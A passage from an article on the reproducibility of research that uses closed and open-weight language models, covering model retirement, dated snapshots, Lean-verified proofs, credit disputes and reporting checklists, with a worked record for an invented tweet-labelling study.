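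### The case against closed models

Critics raised many of these problems in 2023. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) addressed junior researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Many worried that reviewers would expect every paper to include a comparison with ChatGPT or GPT-4. Rogers proposed that reviewers not be allowed to require a baseline, an existing system to compare against, unless it is "open and reasonably reproducible".

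In Rogers's sense, a model is open if people can download it, run it offline and share it, and its developer documents the training data for each version. A model is reasonably reproducible if its developer has published enough for someone else to train it again, even if that would take a supercomputer. Many open-weight models fail this test because their developers do not document the training data.

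Suppose a team reports that its new method beats GPT-4 by three points. To credit the method, the team would have to show that GPT-4 does not already use something similar, that neither model saw the test questions in training, and that the gap does not come from model size, training data or a lucky seed. OpenAI has not published the information needed to show any of this. Rogers notes that OpenAI left the BIG-bench benchmark out of its GPT-4 report because the test data had leaked into training, but included results on a writing exam that was just as contaminated.

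Rogers would still allow a closed model as an upper bound, showing what some unknown combination of methods and data can achieve. The rule restricts only what reviewers can demand. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the field's main conferences, now tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. As of March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models. Rogers's broader claim that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" is harder to accept, since even an upper bound gives researchers some information.

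The political scientist Arthur Spirling (2023) made the argument to scientists in general in *Why open-source generative AI models are an ethical way forward for science*. The article called for a large public project to build open models, similar to CERN, the international particle physics organisation. Spirling pointed out that a group trying to replicate a study done with a closed model cannot know whether the company will still support the model. Researchers also cannot know what texts the company trained it on, which might include people's private messages.

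Such a project already had a precedent in BLOOM, a model that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had built with more than 1,000 volunteer researchers and some money from the French government. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* summarises the difficulties that Spirling foresaw. Open models generally have less funding, and models can become obsolete within weeks or months. Scientists can use weights that companies such as Meta release, and a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but scientists depend on its goodwill for the next ones.

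Psychologists are now having the same debate. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, want researchers in the field to prioritise open models and standardise what they report. This would still allow closed models where a study needs them. McLoughlin also worked on *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026).

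### When a closed model is the right choice

Researchers most often choose a closed model because it performs better. Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone does not justify the choice, because outsiders can't check how the company obtained its scores. They are right about advertised scores, but researchers can also test several models on a few hundred hand-labelled examples from their own study. The closed model's advantage is sometimes small. In Baumann and colleagues' test of social science hypotheses, labels from GPT-4o and from the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B led to wrong conclusions almost equally often.

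Closed models are also cheaper and easier to start using, because the researcher needs no hardware and little technical skill, but this advantage has shrunk. Styler, a linguist at the University of California San Diego, reports that models running on consumer hardware do surprisingly well on some tasks but are much weaker at recalling facts. Michaelov and colleagues note that the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. They add that a low price doesn't help if the study can't support its conclusion.

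A closed model is the only sensible choice when a study is about a product that the public uses. A study of whether a popular chatbot misleads voters has to test that chatbot, including its hidden instructions. The altered system prompt that made Grok post antisemitic messages would interfere with a study of xAI's language model, but it is central to a study of what people read on X. Michaelov and colleagues accept such research and compare it with earlier work on gender bias in Google Translate.

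The resulting claim is about a product at a particular time, so, like an opinion poll, it may not hold months later. Rogers considers independent studies of commercial systems necessary but warns that a company can patch the specific outputs researchers report without fixing the cause. The original finding may therefore have been correct even if a later test finds nothing wrong. Rogers suggests also studying users, for example how often they check a chatbot's answers, because a company can't change that result by patching a few outputs.

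Companies keep models closed partly to protect their business. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) cites growing concern about misuse as another reason, and examines what access outside researchers would need. Providers could remove much of the credit assignment problem without publishing weights by letting researchers query the language model on its own, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

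### Whether dated snapshots are stable enough

Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that let users choose an exact model version, kept it available for a reasonable period, and gave trustworthy assurances of both.

Dated snapshots let users choose an exact version. Most remain available for one to three years, which is often long enough for the original team to finish its work, but someone who reads the paper two years later can rarely repeat the work with the same version.

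Trustworthy assurances are harder to give, because users have only the provider's word that a snapshot does not change. Field evidence gives some support to OpenAI's word. Chauvin and colleagues suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints they monitored, but on none of OpenAI's 19. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed as often as the other 170, the chance of finding none would have been about 3%. This assumes that changes to different endpoints are independent, which may not be true of a single company's endpoints. The monitoring lasted about four months and would have missed small changes.

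The claim that no provider offers stable versions is therefore correct if outsiders must be able to verify stability, but too strong if it means that every closed model changes unpredictably. For model evaluation, closed models could be said to support conclusions "for a limited time" rather than "only in principle". A researcher who measures the accuracy of the dated GPT-4.1 snapshot can support a claim about that snapshot, and others can test the claim until OpenAI shuts the model down on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to check the published figure by running the model.

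Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reject papers that use closed models but don't address these problems. A paper should be able to pass such a review if it names its snapshot and limits its claims to that snapshot, but not if it identifies its model only as "ChatGPT" and draws conclusions about language models in general.

### Open weights on someone else's server

Companies that host open-weight models sometimes serve something other than the published weights, as the audits of Llama endpoints and Together AI's redirected Mistral requests showed, and they retire open models too. This limits the usual advice to avoid the problem by using open weights. Michaelov and colleagues recommend low-cost hosts to researchers without the hardware, but the evidence contradicts their claim that these services "all resolve the versioning problem".

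Open weights solve the versioning problem when researchers run the model themselves or can confirm that the host runs the published files unaltered. Even then, a different GPU or software version can change some of the model's output.

A host that alters an open model harms research less than a closed model that changes, because the original weights remain available for comparison. Suppose a political scientist labels tweets through a host that runs a compressed version of Llama. A colleague later downloads the weights, repeats the study and gets different labels. If the political scientist saved the host's complete answers, the colleague can use Gao and colleagues' test to compare them with the downloaded model's answers, and may discover that the host was not running the original weights. If the study had used a closed model that was later retired, the colleague could not make this comparison.

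Published weights also don't reveal what the model was trained on. Rogers gives the example of early reports that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly. If the training data included many chess games, it is hardly surprising that the model can predict plausible moves. The same doubt applies to an open-weight model whose developer keeps the training data secret. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families whose developers publish the data, the training code and intermediate versions from training. These models are better suited to studying where an ability comes from, even if other models have more abilities.

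### Results that others can check without the model

Much research uses a language model only to produce something else, such as a set of labels, a program or a proof. Other people can then check the product, repeat the process that produced it, or try to understand why the process gave that result. Only repeating the process always requires the original model.

A librarian who has the text of a medical search that ChatGPT wrote can run it in PubMed today and count the relevant studies it misses, even though that version of ChatGPT is no longer available. But no one can repeat the process, because that would require asking the same version for a new search.

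Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a long-open problem in topology. The conjecture held that every space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere when stretching and bending are allowed also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains the difference with the function y = x³, which pairs each number with exactly one cube. The function and its inverse, the cube root, are both continuous, but the cube root's graph is vertical at zero, so the inverse is not smooth there. Ordinary lines can still be matched smoothly using a different pairing. To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI's model had to find one space that matches the sphere but has no pairing with it that is smooth in both directions.

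OpenAI has neither named nor released the model, so nobody else can run it. This has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. OpenAI published the main result as a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a theorem is a precise statement built from definitions, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules. A public build accepted the proof with Lean's standard axioms and no steps left unproved. Checking the proof doesn't involve a language model, so random sampling, server load and model retirement can't affect the check.

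A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) shows how an outsider can do this. The auditors saved an exact copy of the files, compared the Lean statement with the standard conjecture to look for hidden assumptions, and examined which other files the proof relies on. The last step is to rebuild the proof on one's own computer. These steps take some expertise but don't require OpenAI's cooperation.

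The Lean theorem proves that one such sphere exists, but it does not cover other results in OpenAI's papers, including that there are infinitely many. The lead paper reaches its conclusion by a different route, using mathematics that Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that this route has no Lean proof yet. Morrison has opened a public project to write one, inviting people to use their own AI systems. The finished proof would be just as reliable if the contributions came from dozens of models whose versions nobody recorded.

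The proof doesn't show how much people guided the model or how many attempts it needed. Both matter for a claim about the model, such as what share of open problems it can solve. To check such a claim, outsiders would also need to see the failed attempts, but a proof file contains only the successful one.

### When the dispute is about the process

Checking the product settles much less when people disagree about how it was found. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reported on the resulting dispute for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially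 the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

Biologists can check the enzyme system itself by looking for its genes in DNA databases, making the enzymes in a laboratory and testing what they do. Their function was still unknown in early October. If the system works as a new kind of gene editor, the discovery would be more valuable, but that would not show who made it first or how much Claude did alone.

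Repeating the search would not settle the matter either. If the same agents found the system again with no hints in their instructions, that would show they could have found it unaided, but not that they did so the first time. A rerun with a newer model would be weaker evidence still, because Anthropic's announcement could be in that model's training data. To settle it, an outside investigator would need the original instructions, the agents' logs and records of what went into Claude's training, and only Anthropic is likely to have all of these.

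The enzyme dispute is a credit assignment problem, because human guidance and other people's research are possible sources of the result. The proof of the Poincaré result could raise the same questions, but they would not cast doubt on the theorem. Similarly, the enzymes exist regardless of where the credit belongs, but a claim that AI agents can make discoveries in biology by themselves depends on how much the agents contributed.

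### Understanding why

Mathematicians can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of "conceptual understanding and insight" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

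第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the Fields medallists' reasoning more fully. People who solved a famous problem usually found a new idea or method, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until it could appear in a textbook. The medallists fear that companies competing to solve as many problems as possible will produce true-or-false verdicts without new ideas that others can learn from. They also complain that companies have rushed out some solutions without identifying the new ideas or citing the earlier work they build on, which has led to disputes over credit.

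According to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration a week later. In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expected the objections to become less convincing over time. Mathematicians' idea of what counts as understanding has changed before. They came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take a whole community to interpret what an AI system produces, and that this is not necessarily a fault.

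Nguyen is right that mathematicians already rely on proofs that no one person fully understands. But the classification grew over decades, and the people who wrote each part could explain it. On 6 October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* carried the headline that a "deluge" of 377 OpenAI proofs had bewildered mathematicians. Mathematicians can interpret such proofs one at a time, but it is unclear whether they can keep up with hundreds.

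The tweets and labels are only part of the evidence a political scientist needs to explain why a closed model marked one party's tweets as hostile more often than another's. The scientist may also need to test how the model labels a tweet with one word changed, and nobody outside the company can do that once the provider retires the model. Mathematicians can take as long as they need to understand a published proof, because everything they have to understand is in it.

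## What to record and report

Researchers who use a closed model can expect others to be able to repeat their work for only a year or two. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of specific models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers. For 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper came out or planned to do so within two years. They gathered the retirement dates before OpenAI announced it would shut down GPT-4o in January 2027. GPT-4o accounts for another 15% of the mentions, so the share is probably now above half. Once a model is retired, readers depend on what the researchers saved and published.

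### What the guidelines require

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight guidelines that 22 researchers wrote together and last revised in June 2026. Each separates what authors must do from what they should do. The guidelines apply whenever a model does part of the research or is its subject, but not when it only helps with the writing.

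In medicine, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts TRIPOD, a checklist that many journals recommend for prediction studies. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items, 14 of which apply to every study. Many of the items concern medical matters, such as patient data and ethical approval.

Michaelov and colleagues propose only three questions. Does any main result depend on a model behaving the same way in other cases or at other times? If so, can outsiders identify that model and use an unchanged copy of it? Does the paper give enough information about the model to support the claim? For a model behind an API, the answer to the second question is generally no, unless the provider guarantees that the whole system is stable. Authors who use such a model anyway have to justify the choice.

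| | Software engineering guidelines | Three-question checklist | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Must give exact version, date and chosen settings | Outsiders can identify and run it, or authors justify the choice | Name, version, last training date; date of use for closed models |
| Prompts | Must publish all of them | No item | How the authors designed and selected them |
| Raw outputs | Should deposit them | No item | No specific item |
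| Repeated runs | Should repeat and justify the number | No item | Consistency of outputs, where relevant |
| Open-weight model | Should include one | No item, though the paper recommends one wherever possible | No item |
| Human labels | Should validate; must justify replacing people | No item | Number, background and agreement of annotators |
| If information is missing | Usually a minor revision | Valid grounds for rejection | No rule |

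All three call for papers to identify the model used. They disagree most about what should happen when a paper doesn't. Baltes and colleagues' lenient rule works if the authors still have the version in their files and can add it. If they recorded only "ChatGPT", they can't recover the version when they revise the paper, and Michaelov and colleagues' stricter rule makes more sense.

In their software engineering guidelines, Baltes and colleagues tell reviewers that researchers must fully disclose their scientific instruments, even if they cannot disclose what they are studying. A closed model that labels texts is an instrument, and nobody outside the company can disclose its workings. Read literally, this principle would rule out closed models for labelling, but the guidelines only recommend comparing them with an open model.

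Labelling is also a borderline case for the three-question checklist. Authors can skip the last two questions if they use a model only to produce candidate answers, evaluate those answers by other means and make no general claim about the model. In a typical labelling study, people check a few hundred labels and assume that the rest are about as accurate. Authors can test this assumption with a random sample because it concerns a fixed set of existing labels. Authors who recommend the model for labelling other texts are making a general claim.

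Conferences mostly regulate what authors disclose. Under the ACM's 2026 authorship policy, as Baltes and colleagues report it, authors who used AI to carry out a study have to explain how in their methods section. An author could satisfy this policy by naming a model that nobody can run any more. The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, covers matters such as the experimental setup and statistical reporting.

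Guidelines don't guarantee good reporting. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that authors often omitted details of their prompts and seldom shared code. None of the eight studies of chatbots for cancer patients in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* gave its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline. Some of these studies may have been under way before TRIPOD-LLM appeared in January 2025.

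### Raw outputs let others check the analysis

A model's saved answers remain useful after the model is retired because anyone can use them to repeat the analysis. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own study, which had asked language models to describe the structure of prompts. Of the seven claims and assumptions they re-examined, only one remained strongly supported. They found every failure without collecting new data, which would often have been impossible because they could no longer query 10 of the 15 models named in the study. They released their scripts and the 293 raw structures the models had produced.

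Wolfrath and colleagues' study illustrates the need for such a deposit. They used GPT-4o to extract the model names from 61,077 abstracts, and they report the snapshot, host and temperature. According to their data statement, the abstracts are public and the code is available on request, but the statement doesn't mention the extracted names. Anyone who doubted the 42% figure might have to repeat the extraction with GPT-4o before the model shuts down.

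Researchers should save the complete response to each request, including answers they later discard. A log of the failed attempts would have prevented much of the confusion over the medical search study. Baltes and colleagues recommend but do not require depositing logs in most studies, though a requirement would be reasonable for a labelling study. Five thousand responses of a few kilobytes each take up less space than a short video.

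### Prompts, code and settings allow a rerun

*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed members of the committees that select papers for software engineering conferences, and 69% considered the full prompt essential. Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that formatting alone can change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so paraphrasing the prompt is not enough. If a script builds prompts from a template, authors need to publish the template, some completed examples and the rules for assembling the prompts.

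Baltes and colleagues give an example statement for a GPT-4 study that lists the version, host, temperature, top-p, maximum length, seed, date and fingerprint. Several of these fields no longer exist for the newest closed models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a checklist called VERSIO-AI that fits those models better. It includes the access tier, the reasoning mode and effort level, and the tools and software around the model.

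Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can record exactly what they ran. Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. Another researcher can then download the weights and compute the checksum to confirm that the files are the same. The record should also name the GPU, software version, number format and batch size, since each can change the rounding in the model's calculations.

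### Repeated runs, an open model and human labels

Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 programming benchmarks, 64% of which reported a single run without controlling for randomness. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual answers differ. Replicators can apply that standard only if the original authors publish a distribution.

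Running an open-weight model alongside a closed one gives others a second result they can still reproduce after the closed model is retired. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 code changes written by AI agents, did this with two commercial models and one open model. The researchers ran the open model on their own machine, fixed its exact revision and used checksums to verify the software environment. If both kinds of model support a finding, it doesn't depend on the closed one. If they disagree, the finding is sensitive to the choice of model, but readers can't tell which result is right.

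A link to an open model may not be enough. One of the models that the self-audit could no longer query was gemma3:12b, an open-weight model that the service had retired in July 2026. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, if the licence allows, to keep a copy. Keeping a copy is easy for an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. Qwen3-235B would take about 470 GB, so researchers may have to settle for a checksum and a public link.

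Human labels test whether the answers are correct, which repetition and agreement between models cannot establish. Baltes and colleagues want the human coders to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8 among themselves. This measure of agreement corrects for chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. For a program or a mathematical proof, a test suite or proof checker can replace human labels.

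### A complete record for 5,000 labels

Suppose a political scientist uses Claude Opus 5.5 to mark 2,500 tweets from each of two parties as hostile or not. The model marks 30% of party A's tweets and 26% of party B's as hostile. The table gives a complete record for this invented study.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Party A's tweets were hostile more often than party B's; no claim about the model's general ability |
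| Model and host | Claude Opus 5.5, with the name returned in each response; Anthropic's own API, version dated 21 October 2026 |
| Date | 1–2 December 2026; exact time saved for each request |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Not set, because the API rejects custom values for this model |
| Reasoning | Always on; effort set to "medium"; text not returned, number of tokens saved |
| Automatic fallback to another model | Off |
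| Prompt | Full template and coding instructions; one tweet per request; no system prompt |
| Failures | 12 refusals, excluded and listed; 3 malformed answers, requested again once |
| Repeated runs | 500 random tweets labelled five times; two runs disagreed on 6% on average |
| Human labels | Two trained coders, alpha 0.84; 250 random tweets per party, each with a 10% chance of selection |
| Accuracy | False alarms and misses, reported separately for each party |
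| Open-weight model | Llama-3.1-70B on the same 5,000 tweets; gap of 3.1 points; checksum, GPU, software, number format and batch size |
| Deposit | All responses, labels, prompts and scripts, with a checksum for each file |

The claim comes first because it determines what other information readers need. A claim about Claude's ability to detect hostility would need more evidence than a claim about these tweets.

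The repeated runs show how much the gap between the parties would vary if the study were rerun. If a model marks a tweet as hostile with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), so an average disagreement of 6% means that p(1 − p) averages 0.03. The variance of one party's rate between runs is 0.03 / 2,500. The gap between the parties has twice that variance, or a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points. The difference between the original gap and a rerun's gap has a standard deviation of 0.69 points, so 95% of reruns on the same model should come within about 1.4 points of the published gap.

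A colleague who finds a gap of 3 points has therefore reproduced the result. Even a gap of 2.6 points, at the edge of the range, would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), so the conclusion would still hold. A gap of 1 point would suggest that something other than sampling had changed.

The researcher reports accuracy separately for each party to reveal errors that lean towards one of them. The researcher also records each tweet's chance of selection, because design-based supervised learning needs it to correct the gap.

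Authors should never report a temperature that the model didn't use. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reprints GUIDE-LLM, the behavioural science checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues, which lets authors write "N/A" and add a reason if helpful. Authors should give the reason here, because "N/A" alone could mean that they never checked. The methods section might say: "We did not set temperature, top-p or top-k, because the API rejects custom values for this model. The model reasoned before every answer, which users cannot turn off." If a service silently ignores the setting, authors should say that they requested temperature 0 and that it had no effect.

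### What changes for agents

An agent's result depends on the model, the tools it could use and what those tools returned. Baltes and colleagues distinguish the interaction log, which contains the prompts, the answers and any human approvals, from the runtime trace, which contains each tool call with its inputs and result. Researchers should save both, with the entries in order. The trace can show whether an agent solved a problem by reasoning, by running a program or by finding the answer online.

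The record should also include the version of the agent program, any instruction files and the complete list of tools, since the wording and order of the tool descriptions affect which tool a model chooses. The list doesn't show how the agent used the tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run almost any command on the computer with a single tool, so only the trace shows which commands it ran.

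Full traces are practical to publish. Baltes and colleagues describe how Bouzenia and Pradel converted the records of three programming agents into one format and released 120 runs containing 2,822 exchanges with a model.

Web pages can change or disappear, so recording an address and a date isn't enough. Researchers should also save the text of each page as the tool passed it to the model, which may differ from what a person sees in a browser. They should save the list of search results in the order the agent received them. For work on software, they should record the exact version of the code the agent started from.

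Saved pages allow only a limited rerun. A colleague can give the agent the same pages as long as the agent makes the same requests. If the agent searches for something that wasn't saved, the colleague has to use the live web or end the run. The saved pages are most useful for checking whether they supported the agent's conclusions.

Commercial products may not display every tool call their built-in agents make. Authors can then save only what the product displays, and Baltes and colleagues require them to acknowledge the incomplete record as a limitation.

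### Objections

Angermeir and colleagues found no reporting practice linked to better reproducibility, but five studies are too few to reveal a link reliably. Even if both partly reproducible studies had named the model version and the other three had not, that pattern would arise by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two studies out of five.

Several of the 13 studies that did not run had missing files, which shows the benefit of sharing complete code. Angermeir co-wrote the software engineering guidelines. Still, no study has yet shown that papers that follow a checklist reproduce more often. Naming the model snapshot helps a colleague work out why a rerun differs, though it doesn't make the result stable.

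When outputs contain private or licensed text, Baltes and colleagues suggest replacing names and proprietary code with placeholders, or publishing representative examples if full disclosure is impossible. In the tweet study, the researcher could publish the labels with tweet identifiers and keep the text in a restricted archive. A public checksum would let approved readers confirm that the restricted file is the original. The model's explanations need the same protection because they may quote the tweets.

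For their own reruns, Angermeir and colleagues wrote software that downloads each study's files from the original source and then applies any changes openly. This avoids republishing material that has no licence, but it stops working if the original source disappears.

Repeated runs take money and energy, but researchers don't have to repeat everything. In the tweet study, labelling 500 tweets four more times takes 2,000 additional requests, compared with 20,000 for all 5,000 tweets. The smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of how often labels change, and it might miss a few unusual tweets that affect a regression. Long agent tasks are expensive to run and their results vary widely, so there may be no cheap way to measure the variation. Authors who can afford only one run should make weaker claims.

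Hidden reasoning is the hardest problem because researchers cannot deposit text they never received. They can save the number of reasoning tokens and any summary the provider offers, but a summary may leave out the step that decided the answer. Researchers can still check the answers against human labels, but this does not explain why the model gave them. A study of the model's reasons therefore needs an open-weight model whose full reasoning the researcher can save.

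### What providers, journals and funders would have to do

Researchers can record a model's name, but only the provider knows which system was running under that name. A useful change log would give the date of every change that can affect the output, including changes to hardware, number formats and hidden instructions. Each response could include a code that researchers can look up in that log, which they can't do with OpenAI's fingerprint.

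Providers could also return an error for requests to retired models instead of redirecting them. They could give researchers occasional access to old models, as Anthropic could do with the weights it has preserved.

Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require papers to report a specific model version string, much as clinical studies report the lot numbers of drugs. They also suggest a separate field for the model version and the date of use. Such a field would have made their own study easier, because they had to extract model names from abstracts with a language model and exclude papers that gave only a family name such as "ChatGPT".

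Journals and conferences would also have to check what authors deposit. The ACM doesn't prescribe how reviewers should evaluate code for its badges, and many packages badged "reusable" later fell short of that label. A basic check would be to recompute the published figures from the raw outputs. This needs no access to the model, so an editor could repeat it years later.

A study can be rerun on its original model only until the provider retires that model. Where the retirement date was known, Wolfrath and colleagues found a median of 538 days between publication and retirement. Few researchers have much to gain from repeating someone else's study in that time, so funders would probably have to pay for reruns. They could choose the studies that other work relies on most and commission the reruns when a provider announces a shutdown. Anthropic's usual notice would leave about 60 days to complete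 them.
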